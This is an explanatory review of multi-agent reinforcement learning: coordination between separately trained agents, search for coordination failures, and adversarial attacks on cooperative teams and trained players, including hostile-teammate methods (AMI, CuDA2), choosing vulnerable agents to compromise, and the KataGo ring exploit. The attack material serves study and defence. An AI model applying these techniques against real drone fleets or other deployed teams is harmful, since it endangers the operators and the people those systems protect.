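In the two-gate game, a pair of defenders from separate training runs leaves a gate open half the time on average. Researchers measure this problem by comparing cross-play, the score of agents paired from different runs, with self-play, the score of agents that trained together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the underlying problem as zero-shot coordination, in which agents from separate developers must cooperate at their first meeting and the developers may agree beforehand only on a training method.

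Their simplest example has ten levers. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one, and they score only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine, but agents trained separately rarely settle on the same one, so pairing them would yield about 0.11 points on average. Only the tenth lever stands out from the rest, so agents that haven't trained together should both pull it.

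Other-Play turns this reasoning into a training method. The developer lists the symmetries of the task, meaning the ways to swap labels that leave the task unchanged, such as exchanging two equal levers. Training then looks for the policy π that scores best with a randomly relabelled partner:

maximize the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries φ

J is the expected reward, π¹ and π² are the two agents' policies, and φ(π²) is the second policy with its labels swapped. A convention that depends on an arbitrary label fails with most relabelled partners, so the agents learn not to use it.

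Hu and colleagues tested the idea on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards but their own and give one another a limited number of hints. The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffled them during training. The researchers trained twelve agents with each method, varying the network design and the random seed. They built on SAD, which was then the leading reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi.

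| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so nobody could have predicted the collapse to 2.52 from them. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Card prediction, an extra task of judging which cards are playable, also helped a great deal, so the best result is not due to Other-Play alone.

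Twenty members of a board game club then averaged 15.75 when playing with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a published self-play agent. That self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed. A high cross-play score with other agents is therefore weak evidence that an agent will work well with people.

Other-Play needs a difference between the options that both agents can use to coordinate. In the bare two-gate game, swapping north and south changes nothing, so no policy can score above one half with relabelled partners. If one gate were nearer to the first defender, "the first defender takes the nearer gate" would still work after any relabelling. Developers can also write a rule that the lower-numbered drone goes north. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes agents that discover useful symmetries themselves during training.

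Separate suppliers would also write their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by training Other-Play agents with 22 variants of the code. They discarded eleven variants whose agents played badly even with their training partners. Among the rest, pairs from the same variant averaged 4.89 and pairs from different variants 4.85, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. This is encouraging for suppliers who agree on Other-Play, but the result covers one game and one underlying algorithm, and it does not apply to suppliers who choose different methods.

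### Unfamiliar people and places

Another common approach trains an agent with many different partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that this often doesn't prepare the agent well enough for partners it hasn't trained with. They instead block some states during training, which creates virtual environments and exposes the agent to a wider range of imperfect partners. They also report strong results when the agent works with people.

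A drone may also meet a new partner in a new place. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied that combination in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, with funding from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory among others. In one task, two agents had to reach the same goal and stay there. Agents that trained with copies of themselves across many layouts coped well with new layouts, but they still formed private conventions. When both the layout and the partner were new, they scored only about half as much as agents trained with the researchers' own method.

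The new method first trains several partners across many layouts and keeps copies from early, middle and late in their training. Another agent then trains with all of these copies and also learns to predict the next state. Because the next state depends partly on the partner's action, learning to predict it encourages the agent to track what its partner is doing. In the cooking game Overcooked, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens. The agent trained with the new method earned the highest average score, although it had never trained in those kitchens and most of its rivals had. Players also found it less frustrating. The game has only two cooks and a fixed set of rules, so it is much simpler than a pilot directing several aircraft.

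### Mixed fleets and lost vehicles

Drone teams face the same problem when a fleet mixes suppliers or software versions. *HOLA-Drone* (2024) placed one learning drone among unfamiliar teammates to chase several targets, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the problem to several learners in *AT-Drone*. Their simulated teammates included drones that simply chased the nearest target and drones trained in separate runs. The reward penalised flying too close to teammates or obstacles.

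Mixed teams still collided often, even though training penalized collisions. With three obstacles and a random mix of teammates, the collision rate was 31.6% for ordinary self-play agents and 16.8% for the best method. With five obstacles, three targets and teammates that chased the nearest target, all four methods had rates between 58% and 68%. The method that did best overall had the highest of these rates, though its results varied widely. The simulated area was small and crowded, so these rates are a poor guide to those in open airspace.

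A lost vehicle is easiest to replace when the spare carries the same network. Even then, if the team assigns roles by agent number, the spare needs the lost vehicle's number, or two vehicles may fill one role while another role stays empty. A spare that joins midway also lacks the observation history that a recurrent policy relies on. Developers therefore have to include late arrivals in training or testing.

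If the spare has a newer version of the software, the number of combinations grows quickly. With four roles and five versions in service, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible teams, and only five of them use one version throughout. A fleet operator could test a sample of mixed teams, require each new version to work with the previous one, or update every vehicle at once.

### Searching for coordination failures

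Testers also cannot try every starting position, so they need a way to find the ones where a team is likely to fail. Gross and colleagues define a coordination failure as a failure caused by agents making incompatible choices, not by one agent's inability to act well alone. Each agent does what it estimates to be best, but the team misses the shared goal.

Their method, DisQ, uses the agents' own value estimates. Agents trained on one reward should expect roughly the same future reward from the same situation. If one agent's best action promises 100 and a teammate's promises only 20, at least one estimate is wrong. For a state s, DisQ adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

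D(s) = Σ |max Qᵢ − max Qⱼ|, over all pairs i < j

A Q-value gap exists when D(s) exceeds a threshold λ. DisQ then works as follows:

1. Run the team from 25 starting states and set λ so that about 90% of them fall below it.
2. Generate a new starting state, either at random or with a genetic algorithm that combines and alters the starting states with the lowest rewards.
3. Calculate D(s) from the networks without running the simulator.
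4. Run the episode only if D(s) is above λ, and otherwise generate another state.

The researchers tested four simulated tasks. In Simple Spread, two to six agents cover landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent directs another to a landmark. In Coin Collector, agents work together to gather coins, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, a fighter and a healer hold off attackers. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was in the lowest 5% of rewards from random testing of the same team. The table gives the share of executed episodes that failed for selected teams.

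| Task and training | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread, 2 agents, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Coin Collector, shared network | 8.6% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 25.0% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

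DisQ saves the most effort when each episode takes a lot of time or computation to run. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing needed 25,000 episodes to find 1,250. In the three-agent Simple Spread test, DisQ made the genetic search worse by steering it away from most of the failures it found without DisQ. In Knight Wizard Zombies, DisQ made no real difference, since the agents' starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in reward.

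Checking only the starting state also misses gaps that appear later. When two agents with separate networks failed at Simple Spread, 22% of the failures had a gap at the start and another 60% developed one only later. Monitoring the gap throughout an episode could catch more of these failures, but testers would then have to run every episode.

As published, DisQ also does not suit MAPPO or QMIX, the two leading methods for training a team. DisQ needs a separate value estimate from each agent, but MAPPO's usual central critic gives every agent the same estimate, so the gap between estimates is always zero. QMIX produces individual values but trains them to give the right team value after mixing, so they need not agree with one another.

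Measuring failure by low reward doesn't show whether the agents clashed or one of them played badly. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, collisions occurred in 48% of failed episodes, but also in 22% of episodes that didn't fail. The measure also misses any harm that the reward leaves out.

Agreement between estimates doesn't prove coordination either. Two agents stuck at (B, B) in the Climb Game both correctly expect 7, so the gap between their estimates is zero even though they could have scored 11. The gap is also zero for two defenders from separate runs who both learned to go north and each expect a perfect score of 1. Together they would leave the south gate open, and testers would discover this only by running the two together.

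## How much harm can one hostile teammate do?

In the coordination failures above, every member is trying to help. A hostile teammate is a member that an adversary controls or has replaced, and it acts to make the team fail. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, found that one such member cut the win rate of a simulated team of eight from 100% to 25%. It is hard to tell how much of this harm comes from the hostile member misleading the others and how much from the team losing a working member.

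### How a member turns hostile

An adversary might capture a drone and change its software, or hijack its controls in flight. Drone swarms usually use cryptography to check a member's identity when it joins. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) points out that such checks are poor at detecting a drone that an adversary takes over later. Some systems are open to outsiders, so an adversary can take part directly, for example by driving a car among self-driving ones.

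*Adaptive Mitigation of Insider Threats via Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines an insider as a member that departs from the team's best joint strategy while appearing to cooperate. It may switch sides at a time the others do not know. Engineers call a member a Byzantine agent if it may behave arbitrarily badly without the others knowing which one it is. Teammates may notice that a crashed drone has stopped moving, but a Byzantine agent keeps acting and still looks functional, as *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) emphasises.

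### Why cooperation raises the stakes

Suppose that, by convention, the first of the two gate defenders goes north and the second goes south. If a fault makes the first defender choose at random, the team still covers both gates half the time. If an adversary controls the first defender, it can send that defender south every time, and the team's score falls from 1 to 0. The second defender could prevent this by going north, but its policy is fixed, and going south always worked in training.

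Random faults can be a poor guide to the harm a deliberate attack would do. *Counterfactual rewards promote collective transport using individually controlled swarm microrobots* (2024) describes a physical swarm that learned to rotate a rod. When the researchers replaced half of the robots' chosen actions with random ones, the swarm kept 30% of its performance. An adversary who controlled half the actions could instead choose the most damaging ones.

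In the two-gate game, a hostile defender does no more harm than a missing one, since either leaves a gate open. With three defenders, a hostile one can do more harm. If the second and third have both learned to watch the first and go to whichever gate it leaves free, a hostile first defender can head north until they have committed to the south gate, and then turn away. Their trained response to a teammate has then left the north gate open, although the two of them could have covered both gates by themselves.

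Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, made an early, general version of this argument in a working paper. They argued that methods which help agents learn to cooperate also give an adversary something new to attack, and they gave three examples:

- Public beliefs are shared estimates of what each agent privately knows. An adversary could distort the estimates even if the observations themselves are secure.
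- Mean-field methods let each agent respond to the average of the others instead of tracking them one by one. Many small disturbances could add up to a biased average.
- Sequential social dilemmas are games in which agents choose over time between cooperating and exploiting one another. An adversary could make cooperative agents look like exploiters, so that the others stop cooperating too.

They tested only the attack on beliefs. Two agents each held one of 12 items, exchanged one message each and then had to request the same trade. During training, the researchers used the agents' weights to calculate harmful changes to the beliefs, of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 1,000 episodes, undisturbed teams reached the best policy close to 100% of the time, and disturbed teams did so significantly less often. The result is weak evidence about a hostile member in a fully trained team,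 because the changes were large and the attacker made them while the team was still learning.

### Adversarial Minority Influence

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023; published in *Neural Networks* in 2025) presents AMI, a method that trains one hostile team member to mislead the rest. The name comes from "minority influence", a social psychology term for a few people swaying a majority.

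The attacker in AMI controls one team member but cannot choose which, and in the experiments it always receives the first agent. The attack is black-box, meaning that the attacker does not know the other members' network design, weights or rewards. It also cannot alter what they observe. During training, the attacker has access to the full state of a simulator and to a reward for harming the team. This simulator must include the team's fixed policies, or good copies of them, and let them respond to the hostile member many times. Once deployed, the hostile member relies on its own observations.

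The simplest attack would reward the hostile member only for the team's losses, as earlier researchers did in two-player games. In a team, the members also influence one another, so it is harder for the attacker to learn which of its actions misled whom. AMI adds a reward for influence over each victim. Its starting point is mutual information, a measure of how much one action reveals about another:

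I(a; b) = H(b) − H(b | a)

In this formula, a is the hostile member's present action and b is one victim's next action. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when two outcomes are equally likely. H(b | a) is the uncertainty about b that remains once a is known. Every term is also conditioned on the present state and the victims' present actions.

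Mutual information is a bad goal for an attacker because it also rewards coordinating with teammates. Suppose the first defender picks a gate at random, and the second sees this and goes to the other gate. H(b) is 1 bit and H(b | a) is 0, so mutual information is 1 bit, the highest possible value, yet the pair always covers both gates. If the first defender instead always hovers midway, the second has no cue and picks a gate at random. H(b) and H(b | a) are then both 1 bit, so mutual information is 0, even though the second defender is as uncertain as possible about which gate to choose.

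Li, Guo and colleagues make a similar point about the second term, H(b | a). The victims' policies are fixed, so the attacker can lower this term most easily by matching what they were going to do anyway. The researchers therefore drop it and keep only H(b). In their tests, an attack that used full mutual information often did worse than one with no influence reward, and a larger weight on mutual information made it worse still.

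H(b) alone is not enough either, since it is 1 bit in both of the gate examples. It measures how unpredictable the victim is, without regard to whether the team suffers. Maximising it pushes the victim's average choice towards random behaviour, and the worst joint outcome may need something more specific. AMI therefore replaces random behaviour with a target action for each victim. A second learning agent, the "targeted adversarial oracle", chooses these targets. Training repeats the following steps:

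1. The hostile member plays episodes with the fixed team.
2. A prediction network learns from the recorded episodes to forecast each victim's next action.
3. The oracle, which has access to the full state, improves its choice of target actions by PPO. Its reward is the same as the attacker's, so it learns which combinations of mistakes hurt the team most over time.
4. The hostile member also learns by PPO, with the reward r + λI. Here r is the reward for harming the team, I measures how close the victims' predicted actions come to their targets, and λ sets the weight of influence.

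The attacker needs the oracle only during training. In one StarCraft battle, the oracle set fairly definite targets for two easily influenced victims. Its targets for a victim that was harder to influence varied more, which in effect kept that victim from its best action.

### What AMI did to simulated and physical teams

Li, Guo and colleagues attacked MAPPO teams in six StarCraft battles and six tasks in multi-agent MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which each agent controls some of a robot's joints and the team tries to make the robot move fast. They compared AMI with three attacks from two-player games and with GMA, which was designed to attack observations and which they adapted to control a team member's actions. AMI did the most harm in 10 of the 12 tasks.

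In a battle of 10 Marines against 11, the hostile Marine drew some of its teammates back at the start. The team split into two groups, and the first to arrive faced the whole enemy force. The teammates also spread their shots over many enemies when they should have concentrated on one at a time. *BLAST* (2025) reports a similar lure, in which a team member with a planted backdoor left the main battle but stayed within its teammates' sight, and some of them moved to bad positions.

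The physical test used ten e-puck2 robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place. One robot was hostile, and its reward rose with the distances between all the robots. Over ten runs of each attack on the real robots, the AMI attack's average score was 5.43 higher than the best alternative's, a statistically significant difference. Under the other attacks, the hostile robot drove off and the rest gathered as usual, but under AMI, one of the nine others left the group to join it.

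This is direct evidence that a hostile member can mislead a physical teammate through its movements alone. The harm was modest, since most of the robots still gathered. But the task was simple and took place indoors, with no enemy to take advantage of a robot that strayed.

### Misled teammates or a missing one?

StarCraft results are harder to interpret because a team of ten with one hostile Marine has only nine fighting for it, and the team was already outnumbered. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the AMI study does not establish whether the victims fail because of the hostile member's influence or because they have lost an ally. In their experiments, making one member act at random was alone enough to raise the failure rate severely.

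An experiment can separate these explanations by adding hostile members to a complete team. In *CuDA2*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) started with six Marines that beat six enemies almost every time. They then added one, two or three "traitors", which could not shoot their teammates but could bump into them and spoil their formation. Because the team kept all six original Marines, losing a member could not explain a fall in the win rate.

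Adding one CuDA2 traitor lowered the win rate of teams trained with QMIX, MAPPO and VDN more than adding one that stood still or moved at random. CuDA2's traitors earned extra reward for pushing the team into unfamiliar positions. They collided with their teammates at the start of the battle, then moved back and forth at the edge of the teammates' view. Traitors rewarded only for the team's losses tended to run away, and in teams with two or more traitors, they did clearly less harm than CuDA2's.

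The objection is therefore right that part of AMI's effect in StarCraft probably comes from the missing fighter. But CuDA2 and the physical robots both show that a hostile member can also do harm through the way its teammates respond to it.

### Does a larger team suffer less?

Chen, Wang and colleagues ran AMI against QMIX teams of different sizes and compared it with their own attack, AdapAM. At each step, AdapAM picks one agent and alters that agent's observations to provoke a harmful action, without taking over any member of the team. The table gives the teams' win rates.

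| StarCraft map | Team size | No attack | AMI, one fixed hostile member | AdapAM, one agent chosen at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 8 | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| 1c3s5z | 9 | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| bane_vs_bane | 24 | 100% | 36% | 22% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 94% | 39% | 28% |

The harm shrank as teams grew, but much less than proportionally. One hostile member is under 4% of a team of 27, yet it reduced that team's wins by more than half. The maps also differ in units and difficulty. The team of 27 faces 30 enemies and has little margin for error, so a large team with an easier task might cope better.

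The CuDA2 results fit the same pattern when there are several traitors. Two or three traitors did more harm to a team of six than to a team of eight, which Chen, Liao and colleagues attribute to the higher ratio of traitors to victims. A single traitor did no more harm to the smaller team than to the larger one.

In theory, a very large team could dilute one member's influence. If 64 agents each respond only to the average action of the group, one hostile agent can change the share of the group taking any action by at most 1/64. But real agents also respond to their neighbours, and agents in some positions have more influence than others. An attacker who can choose which agent to compromise may therefore do far more harm than the attacker in AMI, who is assigned the first agent.

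Finding the most damaging group of teammates by brute force is hard, because there are over four billion ways to pick eight members from a team of 64. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a network trained on recordings of normal teamwork to estimate how much the team would lose if particular members turned hostile. One version of the method then adds the most damaging member at each step, and another uses reinforcement learning to pick the whole group. In a simulated battle, the estimates correlated closely with the results of actual attacks (r = 0.97).

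The next table compares random choice with the better of the two versions in that battle. A lower reward means more harm, and rewards can be compared only between teams of the same size.

| Team size | Hostile members | Team reward, random choice | Team reward, targeted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 298 | 282 |
| 64 | 16 | 97 | 72 |
| 144 | 18 | 731 | 505 |
| 144 | 36 | 250 | 86 |

With eight hostile agents in a team of 64, the difference between targeted and random choice of those agents was well within the variation between runs. With the same share of a team of 144, the team earned almost a third less reward under targeted choice than under random choice. The most valuable targets were agents at the front, which met the enemy most often, while those in the middle mattered less. A hostile agent mainly disrupted allies in its own row, by drawing them in different directions and breaking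 up their joint attacks. A large team can therefore have a few positions where losing one agent disrupts others, and its average robustness would not reveal them.

An attacker who controls or disturbs several members can also exploit the team's efforts to recover. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when an attack hits only one agent at a time, the others can learn to compensate. Its attack strikes one agent and then the agents that respond to help it, which does far more harm. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that searches for actions by compromised members that still do damage when the other members can make limited corrections.

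### How realistic is the attacker's simulator?

AMI's least realistic requirement is a simulator in which the team behaves as it would in the field. An attacker could not learn by trial and error against real drones. Peng and colleagues, whose attack uses bystanders instead of teammates, needed 2 million episodes to train two attackers on the eight-Marine map. At one minute per flight, that many episodes would take nearly four years with real drones.

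The attacker therefore needs copies of the victims' policies. Capturing one drone from a team that shares a policy network might provide both the copies and the hostile teammate, and the attacker would then know more than AMI assumes. If the captured drone protects its network, the attacker could train imitations from recordings, as AdapAM does. The recordings must match what each agent observed with what it did, which Andam and colleagues note is also required by earlier black-box attacks. Someone watching from the ground could record a drone's movements but would have to guess much of what its sensors detected.

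Li, Guo and colleagues avoided this difficulty because they had trained the victims themselves. Their robot experiment shows that the attack can still work when moved from simulation to physical robots, but they did not test an attacker with a poor copy of the team. An adversary would also have to model the terrain, the mission and the other side's behaviour, and a software update could make its copy of the team out of date.

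Developers can run these attacks on their own team first. Li, Mao and colleagues note that the recordings their method needs are easier for defenders to get than for attackers. Testing every position this way would show developers which vehicles most need protection from capture.

A hostile member may also be detectable by its unusual actions. Chen, Wang and colleagues tested a detector that predicts each agent's likely actions and flags unlikely ones. They measured its performance by F1, a score that is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed attacks and false alarms. Against AMI, the detector scored 0.77 in the team of eight and only 0.65 in the team of 27, even though the larger team lost fewer games to its hostile member.

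## Can an opponent find behaviour that defeats a trained team?

Unlike a hostile teammate, an opponent acts from outside the team and controls only its own movements, but it may still learn to move in ways that make the team fail. An adversarial policy is trained to make one fixed victim fail through ordinary, physically possible actions. Researchers have used such policies to defeat simulated robots, a Go program far stronger than any human player, and small trained teams. The attackers usually needed much less training than their victims.

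### Exploitability

The exploitability of a policy π is how much more its most damaging opponent gains against it than that opponent would gain if both sides played perfectly:

E(π) = max J(π′, π) − v

J(π′, π) is the opponent's average reward when it plays π′ against π, and v is the opponent's reward when both sides play perfectly. The maximum is over all possible opponent policies π′, and the policy that reaches it is called the best response.

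In rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player's exploitability is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Exploitability would be 1 for a player who always chose rock and 0 for one who chose all three equally often.

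Developers often train competitive agents by self-play, in which an agent practises against itself or its earlier versions. Suppose the agent starts with rock and each new version learns the best response to the last, so the versions cycle through rock, paper and scissors. Each version always beats its predecessor, but the agent never becomes harder to exploit, since every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. A player who chose at random among the first 100 versions would have an exploitability of only 0.01, because 34 of them play rock, 33 play paper and 33 play scissors.

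Nobody can check every possible opponent in a large game, so researchers train an opponent against the fixed policy and measure its gain, which can only underestimate the true exploitability. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes tightening the estimate by training three opponents with different methods and keeping the highest gain. A policy that passes may still have a weakness that none of the three found.

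### Opponents that barely play

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced this kind of attack in *Adversarial Policies*. They used two-player games between simulated robots, in which a runner tries to pass a blocker, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper, or two wrestlers try to stay standing. The victims had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. The researchers froze each victim's policy and used PPO to train an opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The attack was black-box, meaning it did not use the internals of the victim's policy, such as its weights.

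A normal blocker won 47% of its games against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. The adversarial goalkeepers never stood up either.

The researchers then blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a constant. This raised a normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but against the adversarial blocker the blinded runner won 99% of the time. The attack therefore worked by influencing what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it.

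Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win the blocking game. Goalkeepers that did the same won 30% to 50%, so some of the attack's success in the penalty game may be due to poor kicking. Wrestling was harder to attack because a wrestler that falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, which made one victim fall over in 88% of games but worked less well than normal wrestling against the other two victims.

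Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new attacker then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original, this time by lying down and tripping it. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a policy and then freeze it so that further learning cannot introduce new faults, but freezing also gives an attacker a target that never adapts.

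### The attacks on KataGo

The simulated robots were less skilled than people, so their weakness might have come from poor training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested a much stronger victim, KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo learned by self-play. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and each step of this search is called a visit. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

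The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, which puts it between a black-box and a white-box attacker. The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this attack completely.

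The researchers then trained another attacker against the patched program. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won every game against KataGo without search, 97% with 4,096 visits and 72% with 10 million visits. At 10 million visits, one move takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training the attacker took 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

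Although the attacker beat KataGo, which beats amateurs, it was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs.

People could also copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. According to the project's page *Human games*, Pelrine beat a leading KataGo-based bot in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. People can adapt the ring tactic to new opponents better than the network that discovered it. The trained attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games against two other Go programs, but people have used the tactic to beat several.

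### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. First, they attacked networks that KataGo's developer had already begun training with a small share of games that started from positions with rings. Second, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. Third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

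| Version of the program | New attack | Attacker's wins | Victim's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the attacker from the last round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
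| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The retrained programs learned, with little compute, to beat the attacks used in training, but they did not learn the general lesson about rings, which an amateur can pick up easily. The variants that defeated them look much alike to a human player.

The defences did make some attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. This offers little reassurance for teams trained with QMIX or MAPPO, whose agents choose actions directly from their networks, as KataGo does without search. Computing requirements also favoured the attacker, which used less than 5% as much computing as the defender's training. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

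### Go in 2026

KataGo is still hard for a person to beat by playing well. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it by two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin began each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Pelrine, by contrast, could give an earlier KataGo bot a nine-stone advantage and still win with the ring tactic.

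In August 2026 Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs in this way. 凤凰网科技's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes Ke's advice to play dumb, with messy moves that draw the program into following along. Ke said this can work even from nine stones behind. But this is one player's remark, and the measured results above stop at KataGo's May 2024 network.

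### Attacks on whole teams

A team can be exploitable because of its convention, even if each member plays its part perfectly. Suppose two defenders guard three gates and an intruder tries one of them. If the defenders always leave the east gate open, an intruder who knows this succeeds every time. If they choose the open gate at random, the intruder succeeds only a third of the time. The fixed convention's exploitability is the difference between these success rates, 2/3.

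The defenders have to make this random choice together. If each picked a gate independently, they would sometimes pick the same one, and the intruder would succeed (2/3)² = 4/9 of the time. They could carry the same list of random choices, made before the mission, but an enemy who captured one defender might read it.

In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) used a pursuit game in which a team of two or three predators chases faster prey around obstacles on a flat map. They trained the predators together, froze their policies, and then trained the prey as opponents. The prey had no access to the predators' networks and often could not see all the predators.

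This limited view makes learning unstable, so the researchers divided the problem by how many predators a prey can see. Against three predators, each prey learns four policies, one each for seeing zero, one, two or three predators, and switches between them during the chase. Some of these situations are rare, so the policies share some of their training experience. The table shows results for three predators and two prey with a short range of sight.

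| How the prey learned | Episodes in which predators caught prey | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No learning, random changes of direction after collisions | 94% | 13.5 |
| Self-play with another predator team | 94% | 14.3 |
| Training against the fixed predators, one policy | 73% | 6.2 |
| SUB-PLAY | 56% | 3.1 |

Prey that learned by self-play did no better than prey that learned nothing, but prey that practised against the actual team did better. With SUB-PLAY, this practice took 46 minutes on average against predators trained with a central critic, while training those predators took 32 hours. Across all the settings, SUB-PLAY cut the teams' performance to between 52% and 59% of normal on average.

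The prey usually fled to the edges of the map at top speed and dodged from there, which looks more like competent evasion than the blocker's contortions. But the tactic was still specific to the victim team. Against hand-written predators with the same range of sight, SUB-PLAY's prey were caught in 28% of episodes, compared with 23% for untrained prey. Against the learned team, even prey that could not see the predators at all escaped in over a third of episodes. An enemy that has practised enough may therefore need little information during the attack. However, the game is small, and the prey are faster than the predators, an advantage that a real intruder may not have.

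Larger team games provide less direct evidence. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play capture the flag, in which each team tries to steal the other's flag (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). Two professional game testers then spent 12 hours looking for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents, but still won only 25% of games. This is encouraging, but 12 hours allows at most 144 five-minute games, and weaknesses can take much longer to find. KataGo had been in public use for about three years before the researchers found its weakness.

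*StarCraft+* (2025) sets learned StarCraft teams against each other, but both sides keep learning, so the results do not measure how exploitable a team is once it has stopped learning. They do show how much the number of units matters, since on one map the best algorithm could not beat the worst once the worst had one extra unit.

Testers can also search for bad situations without training an opponent. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) describes a search for starting positions in which TiZero, a learned team for simulated 11-a-side football, does much worse than another policy would. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that in some of these positions TiZero scored own goals or made offside errors, and weaker policies did better. An opponent would still have to steer the game into such a position.

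### Training against a population

Developers can look for these weaknesses themselves by training against many opponents. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a general method for this. It keeps a pool of policies for each side and repeats these steps:

1. Play every policy on one side against every policy on the other, and record the average results in a table.
2. For each side, calculate the mix of its policies that is hardest to exploit, judging by the table.
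3. Train a new best response to the other side's mix.
4. Add the new policies to the pools.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock, the first addition is paper. The best mix of rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the next addition is scissors. The best mix of all three is to play each a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit.

League training uses a similar pool, but some members train only to find weaknesses in the main agents. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, this way. Jaderberg and colleagues used a simpler population of 30 agents that played with and against one another. They replaced weaker agents with altered copies of better ones.

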